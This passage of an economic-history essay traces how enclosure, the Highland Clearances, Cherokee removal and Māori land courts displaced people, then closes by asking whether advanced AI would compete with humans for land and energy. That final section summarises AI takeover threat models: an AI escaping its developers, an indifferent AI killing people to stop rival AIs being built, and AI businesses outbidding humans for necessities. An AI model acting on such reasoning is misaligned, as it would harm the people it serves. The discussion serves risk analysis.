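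The estimate shrinks towards zero if the calculation excludes many more than the 100 nearest parishes. The yields come from tithe surveys, which left out the newly enclosed land in some enclosed parishes. The result held, however, when the researchers dropped the areas with the most missing records. The economic historian Robert Allen had earlier compared enclosed and open parishes directly and found wheat yields only 1.9 per cent higher in the enclosed ones. In a sample of 231 farms from about 1770, he found no significant difference in productivity.

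The evidence on inequality is clearer. Heldring and colleagues measured inequality in landholding with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone's land is worth the same and 1 if one person owns it all. Enclosure raised the coefficient by 0.22, a very large change when the average parish was already at 0.74. After enclosure, three families owned 63 per cent of the parish of Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire.

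Records of land owned by charities show that rents also rose, by about a quarter, or five shillings an acre. At that rate, a landowner would need 48 years to recover a cost of £12 an acre, so many of those who chose to enclose must have expected larger gains. Allen thinks the higher rents came largely at the expense of tenant farmers, which would mean that enclosure mostly moved income to landlords. If Heldring and colleagues are right, enclosure also produced more food. On either view, large landowners gained, while many smallholders and users of the commons lost.

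### Why commoners did not die out

Commoners became poorer and more dependent, but their population did not collapse like those in California or Tasmania. England's population nearly tripled between 1750 and 1850. Villagers faced no unfamiliar diseases, and farmers still needed them to plough, hedge, thresh and harvest. Like the Khoikhoi at the Cape, they lost access to land but could work for the people who took it over.

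Heldring and colleagues also found more migration from enclosed parishes. Karl Marx argued that enclosure drove country people into the new factories. Census records from 1851 partly support this, since parishes enclosed by Parliament were more likely to send a large share of their migrants to the industrial north. But many of these parishes were close to that region, and their migrants were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing.

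People who could not find enough work could seek help under the poor law. An Act of 1601 required each parish to support its own poor by taxing the occupiers of local property. Parish officials could give money, food, clothing or work. People usually received help only in the parish where they had legal settlement, which they could gain in ways such as birth, marriage or past employment. In 1802–03 about a million people, or roughly one in nine, received some relief.

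Some parishes topped up low wages. In 1795 magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire drew up a scale based on the price of bread. When a large loaf cost one shilling, a man was to have three shillings a week, plus 1s 6d each for his wife and every child. A couple with three children would therefore need nine shillings, and if they earned seven, the parish would add two.

This minimum probably saved many lives, and England had no major peacetime famine after the 1620s. But it was not a substitute for common rights, because a commoner with a cow did not need to persuade an overseer that she deserved help. Neeson's thesis describes the landless as having become "more dependent on privileges and benevolence". Parliament could also make the terms of relief harsher. In 1834 it tried to limit relief for able-bodied people to workhouses, where conditions were deliberately unpleasant.

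The poor law also gave landowners a reason to want fewer poor people nearby, because any labourer might claim relief at the expense of everyone who paid the parish tax. Some landowners pulled down cottages or refused to build new ones, so workers had to live in the next parish and walk to the farms. In the displacement condition, the potential cost of relief could push W, the value of having people stay, below zero. A guarantee of support protects people well only if those who pay for it can't avoid the cost by getting rid of them.

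### How long higher wages took

Enclosure might still have benefited labourers in the long run if more productive farming had raised their pay, but any such gain took a long time. Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain grew by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Real wages then more than doubled between 1840 and 1900, growing faster than output per worker, but a labourer who was 20 in 1780 would have been 80 when this catch-up began.

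Other economic historians, including Gregory Clark, think wages began improving sooner, in about the 1820s. National averages also hide large regional differences. The agricultural writer James Caird toured England in 1850–51 and found that farm labourers earned an average of 11s 6d a week in the northern counties but only 8s 5d in the southern ones. He attributed the difference to northern mines and factories, which competed with farmers for workers. Southern labourers lived among some of the country's most productive wheat farms, but this did little to raise their pay because employers could easily replace them.

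These figures show that several decades of economic growth could pass before ordinary workers received much of the benefit. They don't isolate the effect of enclosure on wages, because population growth, war, bad harvests and new machinery also affected pay during the same period.

### Kelp and the Highland landlords

In the Scottish Highlands, landlords' need for labour rose and then collapsed within a generation, so the region is a better test of how much that need mattered. Until the 1740s, a clan chief wanted many tenants partly because he could call on them to fight. After defeating the Jacobite rising of 1745–46, an attempt to restore the Stuart kings, the British government took away the chiefs' private courts and military power. Chiefs increasingly treated their estates as a source of rent.

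Many clansmen believed they had a customary claim to live on their clan's land, which they called *dùthchas*, but Scottish courts recognised only the landlord's title. Most ordinary tenants held land from year to year or rented it from a larger tenant, so a landlord could remove them by giving notice. Unlike English landowners, he needed no special Act of Parliament or vote to reorganise land he owned outright.

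Starting in the 1760s, sheep farmers from the south offered much higher rents for Highland hills than the existing tenants could pay. The rent of the Glengarry estate rose from about £700 in 1768 to more than £4,000 in 1802. A few shepherds could run a farm where dozens of families had lived, and many of those families emigrated.

On the west coast and in the Hebrides, however, landlords needed people to make kelp, an alkaline ash used to make soap and glass. Workers cut seaweed from the rocks, often while standing in cold water, then dried it and burned it in pits. About 20 tons of wet seaweed made one ton of kelp. War with France restricted imports of barilla, a competing ash from Spain, and the price of kelp reached about £20 a ton around 1810. Landlords claimed the seaweed as their property and often paid workers £1 to £3 a ton.

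Many landlords moved tenants from inland glens to the shore and divided the land there into crofts, holdings that were often too small to support a family. The historian James Hunter argues that landlords made the crofts this small so that crofters would have to make kelp to pay their rent. The reorganisation could therefore both clear the hills for sheep and provide workers on the shore.

Landlords did not want these workers to leave. When emigration surged after 1800, landlords and the Highland Society, which represented many of them, pressed the government to restrict it. In 1803 Parliament passed the Passenger Vessels Act, which limited how many people a ship could carry for its size and set minimum supplies of food and medical care. The fare to Nova Scotia rose from about £4 to £10 or more.

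Emigrant ships were often crowded and dangerous, so the Act had a humanitarian purpose as well. The government was also at war and needed Highland soldiers. But many of the Act's supporters had an interest in keeping their tenants at home, and Charles Hope, the Scottish law officer responsible for it, later acknowledged that he had meant it to discourage emigration.

### From keeping tenants to shipping them out

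Peace in 1815 brought back competition from barilla. In the 1820s the government cut the duties on barilla and salt, and cheaper salt lowered the cost of making soda in chemical works. By the early 1830s kelp sold for less than £5 a ton. Landlords who had once opposed emigration asked the government to help pay for it. Parliament repealed the passenger restrictions in 1827 but restored milder ones the next year.

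The island of Rum shows how complete the change could be. In 1826 its landlord, Maclean of Coll, cancelled his tenants' debts and paid for about 300 people to sail to Cape Breton in Canada. Others soon followed, and a single sheep farmer took over the island.

Crofters who stayed had come to depend heavily on potatoes, and blight destroyed the crop in 1846. Far fewer people died than in Ireland, partly because charities, the government and some landlords supplied food. But hungry tenants who paid no rent were a cost to the estate. Even after a reform in 1845, Scottish law gave able-bodied people no right to poor relief, but landowners still feared having to pay for more and more of the destitute. Between the late 1840s and the late 1850s, landlords and a charitable society helped about 16,000 Highlanders to emigrate.

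Some of these people wanted to go, but others had little choice. John Gordon of Cluny, who had bought Barra, South Uist and Benbecula from bankrupt families, sent nearly 3,000 people to Canada between 1848 and 1851. Witnesses reported that men working for the estate had hunted down and tied up people who refused to board. Many of the emigrants arrived in Quebec without money or warm clothing.

The reversal is strong evidence that the demand for labour affected whether people could stay. The main change on the kelp coasts between 1803 and 1827 was in how much money landlords could make from their tenants' work. The landlords' legal powers and the tenants' lack of title stayed much the same. In the displacement condition, W was high during the kelp boom and later fell to zero or below. Landlords' debts, the famine and the arrival of new owners such as Gordon also contributed to the later removals,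 so the price of kelp cannot explain every eviction.

As in the colonies, being useful had not made workers secure or free. When the kelp boom ended, the crofters were also in a worse position, because they now lived in crowded settlements on plots too small to feed them without another income.

### What historians dispute about the Clearances

The evictions are known as the Highland Clearances, and the most notorious took place in Sutherland, away from the main kelp districts. Between about 1807 and 1821, the Countess of Sutherland and her husband, the Marquess of Stafford, moved several thousand people, perhaps as many as 10,000, from inland valleys to the coast. They leased the valleys to sheep farmers. Their agents sometimes burned the timbers of houses so that families could not return. Patrick Sellar, an agent who had also leased one of the new sheep farms, stood trial in 1816 over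 deaths connected with the evictions, and a jury acquitted him.

The Sutherland family thought the tenants could still be useful. They spent heavily on roads, harbours and villages, and expected the people they had moved to live by fishing and other work. Many had never fished, and much of the plan failed. Sutherland's population still rose from about 23,600 in 1811 to 25,500 in 1831, so the evictions in those years mainly moved people within the county.

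John Prebble's popular 1963 history presented the clearances as a betrayal of clansmen by their chiefs. Hunter also places much of the responsibility on landlords, who took the profits of sheep and kelp and left the crofters with the risks. Eric Richards gives more weight to poverty and population growth, and doubts that even well-meaning landlords could have supported so many people on such poor land. The growing population supports Richards's view, but landlords had influenced that growth, since many had encouraged people to crowd onto the coast when kelp was profitable.

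T. M. Devine points out that Lowland landlords also removed large numbers of people, especially cottars, who held small plots in return for work. Those removals provoked much less protest than Highland clearances did and are less well remembered, probably in part because displaced Lowlanders could more often find work in nearby villages and towns or on improved farms. A Highland family that lost its land had few employers within reach.

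Highland crofters eventually gained some of the security that the courts had denied them. In 1886, after several years of rent strikes and land occupations, Parliament passed the Crofters Holdings Act. It prevented landlords from evicting most crofters who paid their rent and kept to the terms of their tenancy, and created a commission to set fair rents. It did not return the inland valleys to the families who had lost them.

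## Treaties, courts and the power to resist

Highland crofters won secure tenancies only after rent strikes and land occupations made them hard to ignore. Similarly, the early United States treated Native American nations with some care because fighting them was expensive. Many of these nations had treaties. The Cherokee also had farms, written laws and lawyers who helped win a Supreme Court case, but the government still forced most of them off their land.

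### When buying land was cheaper than war

In 1763 the British Crown declared that only it could buy land from Native nations, and the United States kept the rule after independence. An Act of 1790 made any purchase invalid unless it was part of a public treaty. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022) traces this policy partly to the federal government's weakness. The government had little money and no standing army, and it feared that Native nations would side with a European power. By 1790 it had concluded that buying land cost less than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that letting a few intruders settle on Native land would lead to a war that cost other Americans a thousand times the settlements' value in taxes. The cost of taking the land, C in the displacement condition, was high.

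The balance changed as the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Carlos and colleagues found that even sparse settlement in a neighbouring county made a Native nation more likely to give up land within the decade. They studied 1,855 present-day counties where Native land was first transferred between 1790 and 1871. In half of them, this happened by the end of the 1820s. The wording of land agreements also became harsher over the century. Growing demand would have raised the price of Native land in an open market, but the federal government was the only legal buyer.

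In a letter of February 1803, published as *Jefferson to Harrison*, President Jefferson told the governor of the Indiana Territory how to get Native land without a war. He wrote that Native people who took up farming would see "how useless to them are their extensive forests" and sell them. Government trading houses would offer goods at cost and let influential men run up debts, which they would pay off in land. Jefferson expected Native people eventually to become American citizens or move west of the Mississippi.

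### Cherokee farms and Georgia's laws

The Cherokee took up farming but did not want to sell their land. They built mills, roads and schools, and in 1827 adopted a constitution modelled on that of the United States. They had their own writing system and, from 1828, a newspaper. Some owned Black slaves. *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (Wishart 1995) shows that most Cherokee households grew more food than they needed.

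This success probably made their position worse. *Cherokee Removal* argues that white settlers became more determined to remove the Cherokee when the tribe looked likely to stay for good. Cherokee farmers grew much the same crops as their white neighbours, so they were competitors as well as customers, and their harvests showed how good the land was. The discovery of gold there in 1829 made Georgia want the land even more.

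The historians Lee and Saunt write that in the winter of 1826–27 three southern senators decided that state law could force Native peoples to leave. Georgia declared Cherokee law void, claimed Cherokee land and gave it away in a lottery. John Ross, the Cherokee principal chief, lost his property in the lottery.

The Indian Removal Act of 1830 let the president exchange land west of the Mississippi for Native land inside the states, and provided money for the move. Legally, nobody had to accept. Slave owners wanted the land for cotton, while reformers in the North argued that the country should honour its treaties. The House of Representatives passed the bill by only five votes, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Unworthy Republic*, Saunt's book on removal. The bill would probably have failed without the extra seats that the Constitution gave the slave states by counting three fifths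 of their enslaved people.

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Supreme Court refused to hear the Cherokee's case because it considered them a "domestic dependent nation", not a foreign state. The next year it heard an appeal by Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living in Cherokee country without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

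Georgia ignored the ruling and kept Worcester in prison until 1833. The Court had no troops, and President Andrew Jackson, who commanded the army, wanted the Cherokee to leave. The ruling should have raised N, the penalty Georgians expected for taking the land, but N stayed close to zero because Jackson was unwilling to enforce the ruling.

### The Treaty of New Echota and the march west

The federal government still wanted a signed treaty. In *Cherokee Emigration*, Duffield (2002) recounts how officials arranged a meeting at New Echota in 1835, where Cherokees who held no office in the Cherokee government agreed to removal. About 200 of some 20,000 people ratified the treaty, according to *Trail of Tears*. Some of them believed removal was inevitable and wanted the best terms they could get.

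The treaty gave up roughly 7 million acres (about 28,000 square kilometres) for $5 million, about 70 cents an acre, when the government's minimum price for public land was $1.25. Ross protested that the treaty was fraudulent, but the Senate ratified it in 1836.

The army sent General John Wool to take the Cherokees' guns and keep order. Wool interpreted the treaty strictly. He let the Cherokee hold council meetings, which Georgia had forbidden, and ordered the removal of intruders who had seized Cherokee property in Alabama. State officials complained, and he had to defend himself before a military court, which cleared him.

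Many Cherokees expected the treaty to be overturned and did not prepare to leave. In May 1838 soldiers under General Winfield Scott began forcing them from their homes and into camps. Most then travelled west during the autumn and winter, and the last groups arrived in March 1839. Duffield doesn't doubt that the Cherokees suffered flagrant abuse, but warns that popular accounts rely too much on romanticised memoirs. For example, most people waited in separate camps until they left, not in stockaded forts as many books say.

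Nobody knows exactly how many people died. Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor who travelled with the Cherokee, estimated more than 4,000, according to the National Park Service's *What Happened on the Trail of Tears*. That would be about a fifth of the population if it numbered about 20,000, or about a quarter if it numbered 16,542, as in the 1835 census. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Trails of Tears, Plural* attributes about 2,000 deaths to measles, dysentery and fevers in the camps, and another 2,000 to 3,000 to the journey and the period shortly after arrival. Gregg and Wishart's *The price of Cherokee removal* (2012) puts the total considerably below 4,000.

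About 1,000 Cherokees in North Carolina and Tennessee escaped the roundup, and their descendants are now the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. Native communities in Michigan resisted removal more successfully. Officials pressed them to move west in the 1830s, but only 651 of about 8,000 people went. Some of those who stayed used money from earlier land sales to buy land at public auction. Carlos and colleagues think these communities could resist mainly because fewer settlers wanted land in Michigan than in Georgia. Both places were under the same federal government and the same Removal Act, so the value of the land explains the difference better than the law does.

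### Who paid for removal

The government badly underestimated what removal would cost. In 1828 the Cherokee Phoenix reported a federal agent's estimate that moving the Chickasaw, one of the smaller southern nations, would cost up to $494,750. Congress then budgeted $500,000 for the whole policy. The government eventually spent about $75 million, according to *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*. That was more than $900 for each of the roughly 80,000 people moved.

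According to the bookseller Desertcart's summary of Saunt's *Unworthy Republic*, the government earned about $80 million from selling the land. On these figures, it made a profit of only $5 million before interest. Planters and investors did far better. Northern and foreign investors bought shares in land companies and bonds that paid for the expansion. *Financing Dispossession* (2019) links the South's domination of the world cotton market to the replacement of Native farms with slave plantations.

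Gregg and Wishart estimate that American taxpayers bore about 44 per cent of the total social costs of Cherokee removal. The largest loss for the Cherokee was land they were not paid for, followed by lost farm output. As a share of one year's national income, removal cost the Cherokee more than any major war cost Americans.

In Georgia and Alabama, planters received most of the land's value (L), while taxpayers across the country paid much of the cost of taking it (C). Removal could therefore go ahead even though it brought the treasury little or nothing. A weak group can lose land that is hardly worth the cost of taking if those who want it can pass that cost on to others.

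The money owed to Native nations also gave the government power over them. Connolly's *Vested Interests* describes how federal officials kept most of these payments in trust and released them only if a nation met the government's demands. They invested the funds in state bonds that financed banks and canals. But the payments also helped many of these nations survive.

### Why distant governments gave way

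Governments often tried to restrain their own settlers but usually gave in. In 1807 Congress allowed the army to remove squatters from Native and federal land, but the army rarely did so. As squatters grew in number and political influence, Congress gave them the right to buy the land they had occupied, temporarily in 1830 and permanently in 1841.

In California, a senator used the government's weakness as an argument for giving in to miners. In 1851 federal negotiators signed 18 treaties there, under which Native nations gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, so the nations lost all of this land without compensation. Senator John Weller explained that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that when miners arrived "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders".

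The British government had the same trouble from much further away. A letter from London to Sydney took about four months, so a governor could wait most of a year for an answer. Colonies raised money by selling land. Adhikari finds that colonial governments eventually supported settlers even where officials had tried to curb their violence, as in Tasmania. Settlers also had much control over the local courts.

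In 1835 the House of Commons appointed the Select Committee on Aborigines to investigate how Indigenous peoples had fared in and around British colonies. Its chairman, Thomas Fowell Buxton, had led the parliamentary campaign against slavery. The committee reported in 1837 that contact with Europeans had generally been a disaster for these peoples. It said that Britain had exterminated the Indigenous population of Newfoundland. It also noted that the government had sold South Australian land for 12 shillings an acre before any colonist had landed, and had paid the inhabitants nothing.

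The committee understood that protection failed because settlers in nearly every colony had disputes with Indigenous peoples, and the assemblies that settlers elected could not judge those disputes impartially. It therefore wanted governors and the Crown to control Indigenous policy. It also proposed banning private land purchases, limiting labour contracts to one year, and appointing protectors who would act as magistrates.

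But it didn't propose to give Australia back, because it thought that neither justice nor humanity would gain if Britain withdrew. It asked instead that protectors claim enough land for Aboriginal people to live on. It also advised against treaties, because the stronger party would write and interpret them to suit itself. The Aborigines Protection Society, which campaigned for these peoples in Britain, disagreed, arguing that much of the trouble on the Cape frontier came from having no written treaty, which let each governor change the policy.

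London did sometimes overrule its officials. In 1835 the governor of the Cape annexed land from the Xhosa, a cattle-keeping and farming people, after a war that cost Britain nearly £242,000. Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary, ordered him to give it back, and the committee approved. There were both moral and financial reasons to return the land. Britain annexed much of it again in 1847, after another war.

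In 1838 officials at Port Phillip, later Victoria, began to set up a protectorate with one chief protector and four assistants. They could do little to hold back the sheep farmers, and the colonial government closed it in 1849. Also in 1838, a New South Wales court convicted seven stockmen of murder for their part in killing at least 28 Aboriginal people at Myall Creek, and the government hanged them. The colony's settlers were outraged. Prosecutions on this scale remained very rare, and some settlers became more careful to hide their killings. During the 1850s Britain gave most of its Australian colonies their own elected governments with control of the land, which was almost the opposite of what Buxton's committee had recommended.

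### Māori: from treaty to land court

Britain made a treaty with Māori in 1840, three years after the committee had advised against treaties. Māori were harder to ignore than Aboriginal Australians. They outnumbered Europeans in New Zealand by about 80,000 to 2,000, and many had muskets and recent experience of war. Captain William Hobson, whom Britain sent to negotiate, had only a few officials and police with him.

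The English text of the Treaty of Waitangi gave Britain sovereignty and guaranteed Māori possession of their land for as long as they wished to keep it. In the Māori text, chiefs gave up something closer to the right to govern and were promised that they would keep their authority. Māori who chose to sell land had to offer it to the Crown first. According to Tupu.nz, a government site about Māori land, the Crown used its right to the first offer to buy two thirds of New Zealand, including most of the South Island. It then passed much of the land on to settlers.

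Māori were also useful to the colonists in these years because they grew much of Auckland's food. Their forces fought British troops in the north in 1845–46, and the governor made peace without confiscating land. But Tupu.nz's *History of Māori land* reports that Europeans outnumbered Māori by the 1860s, and most settlers had come hoping to own a farm.

In 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, the centre of a movement that had chosen a Māori king and opposed land sales. Britain eventually had more than 10,000 soldiers in New Zealand. Māori could still win battles. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 defenders in well-designed earthworks drove back a British force of about 1,700 and inflicted more than 100 casualties. But Māori fighters also had to plant and harvest crops, so they could not stay in the field as long as Britain's paid army.

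The colonial government confiscated land to punish what it called rebellion, but it also took land from people who had not fought. New Zealand Wars' *Land Loss* puts the total at 3,490,737 acres, including 1,217,300 in Waikato and 1,244,300 in Taranaki. That was about an eighth of the North Island. The government later returned or paid for part of it.

Māori lost more land through the Native Land Court, which Parliament set up in the 1860s to replace customary ownership with titles that settlers could buy. Under Māori custom, a whole community had rights in its land, and different families might fish, hunt or garden on the same piece. The court could put no more than ten owners on the title to most blocks. Those ten could legally sell the land, even if hundreds of others had customary rights to it. A later law required all the owners to be listed but let each sell a share separately, so a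 buyer could approach the poorest or most indebted first.

A single claimant could bring a block to court. Everyone else with a claim had to attend or risk losing their rights, even if they did not want to sell. Hearings could last for weeks in a distant town, and owners had to pay for surveys, lodging and lawyers. Many borrowed from storekeepers and sold land to repay them. In Hawke's Bay, debts helped force the sale of the large Heretaunga block in 1870. Jefferson had planned to use debt in much the same way, and speculators in Alabama used it in the 1830s to get land from Creek families who had received individual plots.

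The legal historian Stuart Banner called the process "conquest by contract". According to Te Ao Māori News' *Māori Land Court turns 159* (2024), Māori held 80 per cent of the North Island in 1860 and 40 per cent in 1880. Europeans acquired about 8 million acres through the court and other land laws, more than twice as much as the government had confiscated. By 1910 Māori had large holdings only on the East Coast and in the centre of the island, as Te Ara's *Māori land in the North Island, 1860–1939* shows. By 1920 they owned about 8 per cent of New Zealand, an area equal to less than a fifth of the North Island.

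Military strength won Māori a treaty and perhaps 20 years in which the government had to bargain. The land court shows that a people can also lose land under enforceable property rights if someone else writes the rules about who owns it and how they can sell it.

### Nobles and princes

Some conquered peoples kept land and local power because their rulers needed them as intermediaries. After Spain defeated the Aztec Empire in 1521, a few thousand Spaniards had to govern millions of people in central Mexico. They relied on nobles among the Nahua, the peoples who spoke the Aztecs' language, to collect tribute and organise labour. In return, these nobles kept estates and gained privileges such as the right to ride a horse. Their towns had councils and could sue in Spanish courts, where they sometimes won.

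The nobles' position depended on the people below them. Epidemics and harsh conditions killed most of the Nahua population within a century. Spanish officials also began to tax each household directly, and many noble families became poor.

Tlaxcala, a Nahua state that had fought beside Cortés against the Aztecs, did better. The Crown did not assign Tlaxcalans to individual Spaniards as tribute payers, and it let the province keep its own council. In 1591 about 400 Tlaxcalan families moved north to help settle a dangerous frontier in exchange for land, tax exemptions and noble status. Tlaxcala also suffered severe epidemics and lost some of its land to Spanish ranchers, but its separate government lasted until Mexico became independent in 1821.

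Indian princes became more secure after the British found that they needed their support. In the 1840s and 1850s the East India Company annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and took Awadh on the grounds that its king governed badly. Much of northern India rebelled in 1857, but most princes stayed loyal or neutral, and some sent troops to help the British. The following year Queen Victoria promised to respect their treaties and declared that Britain wanted "no extension of our present territorial possessions".

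When British rule ended in 1947, more than 550 princely states still covered about two fifths of the subcontinent. Independent India and Pakistan soon absorbed them, and India ended its payments to the former rulers in 1971. The arrangement had protected princes better than their subjects, who paid for the royal courts and palaces and seldom had a say in government.

### Which protections lasted

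The durations in this table are rough, and most of the protections weakened well before they ended.

| People | Form of protection | What it mainly depended on | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee in the south-east | Treaties and courts | Strength at first, later other people's restraint | 1785–1838 |
| Māori in the North Island | Treaty | Strength | 1840–1863 |
| Xhosa, after the return of their land | Order from London | Restraint and the cost of war | 1836–1847 |
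| Tlaxcala | Privileges and self-government | Usefulness as allies | 1520s–1821 |
| Indian princes after the rebellion | Treaties and royal promise | Usefulness as intermediaries | 1858–1947 |

Usefulness to rulers lasted longest in these cases, but Spain and Britain also had less reason to clear the land of its inhabitants. Both drew much of their income there from the local population's labour and taxes, and neither sent enough settlers to replace that population. Rulers benefit from governing through a chief only if his people have labour or taxes to provide, so economically irrelevant groups can't expect much protection of this kind.

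Strength protected people until settlers outnumbered them or the settlers' government could afford a larger army. Restraint was weakest when its supporters lived far from the land and those who wanted the land could vote. It still mattered, since the Indian Removal Act would have failed if three House members had switched their votes.

Legal promises sometimes became useful again after the danger had passed. New Zealand set up a tribunal in 1975 to investigate breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, and Māori tribes have since received land, money and apologies. The Waikato tribes' 1995 settlement was worth NZ$170 million, though one estimate put their losses at about NZ$12 billion. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Creek reservation in Oklahoma still existed for purposes of criminal law, because Congress had never abolished it. An Oklahoma court applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee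 reservation the next year.

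## Whether advanced AI would compete for what humans need

Foragers and stock farmers fought because they needed the same springs and grasslands. Machines don't eat, drink or breathe, so advanced AI might have little use for the places where people live. If so, colonial frontiers would be a poor guide to how AI would treat humans.

### Why machines might leave the Earth alone

AI systems run on computers, which need electricity, raw materials, cooling and room. They have no direct use for fertile soil or breathable air. Schmidhuber argues that most energy and matter is in space. According to *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun is only eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years.

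In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) explains why he isn't very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes his proposal to develop space faster so that humans and AIs compete less for scarce resources. Smith notes that Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos are already trying to put data centres in space.

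Smith also argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals would not need endless land, water or energy, because it could make itself perfectly content with what it had. Economists usually assume that people, by contrast, would always prefer a little more of something. Smith sees a mild version of this contentment in rich societies, where consumption of goods has levelled off and people spend more on services.

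Smith's proposal for space is sensible, but it assumes that humans and AIs could otherwise compete on Earth. His argument about contentment works only if developers build contented AIs and then stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, doubts that they would. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. The company would regard it as a failure and build another. An AI with little ambition might also create a more ambitious one to do its work. Contented AIs don't protect anybody's land if even one other AI keeps expanding.

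### Using both the Earth and space

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, rejects the idea that AI would have to choose between the Earth and space. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and all other life. Although the Sun has more energy than the Earth's plants and animals, Soares writes that such an AI "can just harvest both" if it would get more energy from the plants and animals than it would use to collect it.

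His reply shows a weakness in the displacement condition, which compares a piece of land with the next best place. That comparison makes sense for a farmer who needs one farm, but an expanding society will soon fill the next best place too, so if it leaves the land alone, it gives up the land's whole value. Cape farmers took the best springs first, and in the 1850s they moved into Bushmanland as well.

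Soares's example of burning living things for fuel is less convincing. He says, from memory, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. On that estimate, burning every forest would give an AI a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight on the same land. The cleared land would receive that much energy again every ten days, so it would be worth far more to the AI than the trees.

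The Earth would also be most valuable to AIs at the start. The first ones will depend on its existing mines, factories and power stations, and would need all of these to build anything in space.

Even AIs that left Earth could destroy what people need to survive. Nearly all food depends on sunlight, and enough solar collectors around the Sun, a structure called a Dyson sphere, would block it. Soares points out that the Earth would then freeze.

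He adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival to the first. An indifferent AI might find it easier to kill these people than to watch them forever. W in the displacement condition would then be negative, as it was for foragers who raided cattle.

### How long growth on Earth could continue

Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. They consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 terawatt-hours used worldwide, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres could use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy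 demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Data centres using 1,000 terawatt-hours a year in 2030 would draw an average of about 114 gigawatts. Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,360 watts per square metre. The planet catches it on a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres and reflects about 30 per cent, so it absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts, about a million times what the data centres would use. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million, so after about 20 more doublings the data centres' consumption would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

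Consumption is set to double in the five years to 2030. It would reach the limit in 2130 if it kept doubling every five years, or in 2050 if it doubled every year from 2030.

People would be in trouble much earlier. Suppose all the electricity comes from solar panels on land, which covers 29 per cent of the Earth's surface, and the panels turn a fifth of the sunlight into power.

| Electricity use by data centres | Doublings after 2030 | Year, if use doubles every five years | Year, if use doubles every year |
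|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the whole world used in 2025 | 5 | 2055 | 2035 |
| Enough to need panels on a tenth of all land | 13 | 2095 | 2043 |
| Enough to need panels on all land | 16 | 2110 | 2046 |
| As much as all the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 20 | 2130 | 2050 |

A tenth of all land is roughly the area the world uses for crops. Once solar panels covered that much, only about three more doublings would be needed to cover all land. Nine tenths could therefore still be free of panels 15 years before they covered everything, or only three years before if growth were fast.

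Nuclear power would need much less land but would add heat. If it supplied data centres with energy equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the extra heat would be about 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the present warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Data centres' consumption would reach that 1 per cent after about 13 doublings.

Growth could stop long before any of this happened. The IEA expects bottlenecks in the next few years, and says the pace of growth also depends on whether investors expect data centres and AI to pay off. Governments could limit construction. More efficient computers help too, but so far they haven't reduced total electricity use. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the energy needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unmatched in the history of energy. Data centres still used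 17 per cent more electricity in 2025, and the agency expects more users and energy-intensive AI agents to keep pushing consumption up.

Data centres can grow quickly now partly because they are a small part of a large system. The world's total electricity use rose by 3 per cent in 2025, a rate that would double it every 23 years. After five doublings, data centres would need as much power as the whole world used in 2025, so total supply would have to grow several times faster than it does today. At 3 per cent a year, 20 doublings would take about 470 years. Doubling every year would probably require AI-run factories that could build more factories.

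AIs might also move to space before they ran short of room on Earth. The Sun gives off about three billion times as much energy as the Earth absorbs, enough for another 32 doublings of energy use, which supports the claim that nearly all the energy is elsewhere. But a civilisation that grew on Earth first would reach the Earth's limit long before the Sun's, and people would be safe only if it moved most of its growth elsewhere before then.

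### How AI could outbid people

AIs or their owners could also buy the resources people need instead of seizing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen through ordinary competition.

They begin by explaining why today's economy serves people fairly well. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, a company that kept its human workers would lose business to one that didn't. Wages would disappear, and a growing share of spending would come from AI-run businesses, which need electricity, land and metals rather than food.

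In the milder outcome, people remain well off through investments or government payments but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse outcome, AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy grows. AI might make cognitive work so cheap by then that people would have endless entertainment, even though they could barely pay for food.

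To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a household spends 40 per cent of its income on food, housing and energy. Its income rises by 2 per cent a year, but AI businesses' demand for land and power raises the cost of these necessities by 7 per cent a year. After ten years they take up 65 per cent of the household's income. After 20 years they cost more than its entire income, although that income has grown by almost half.

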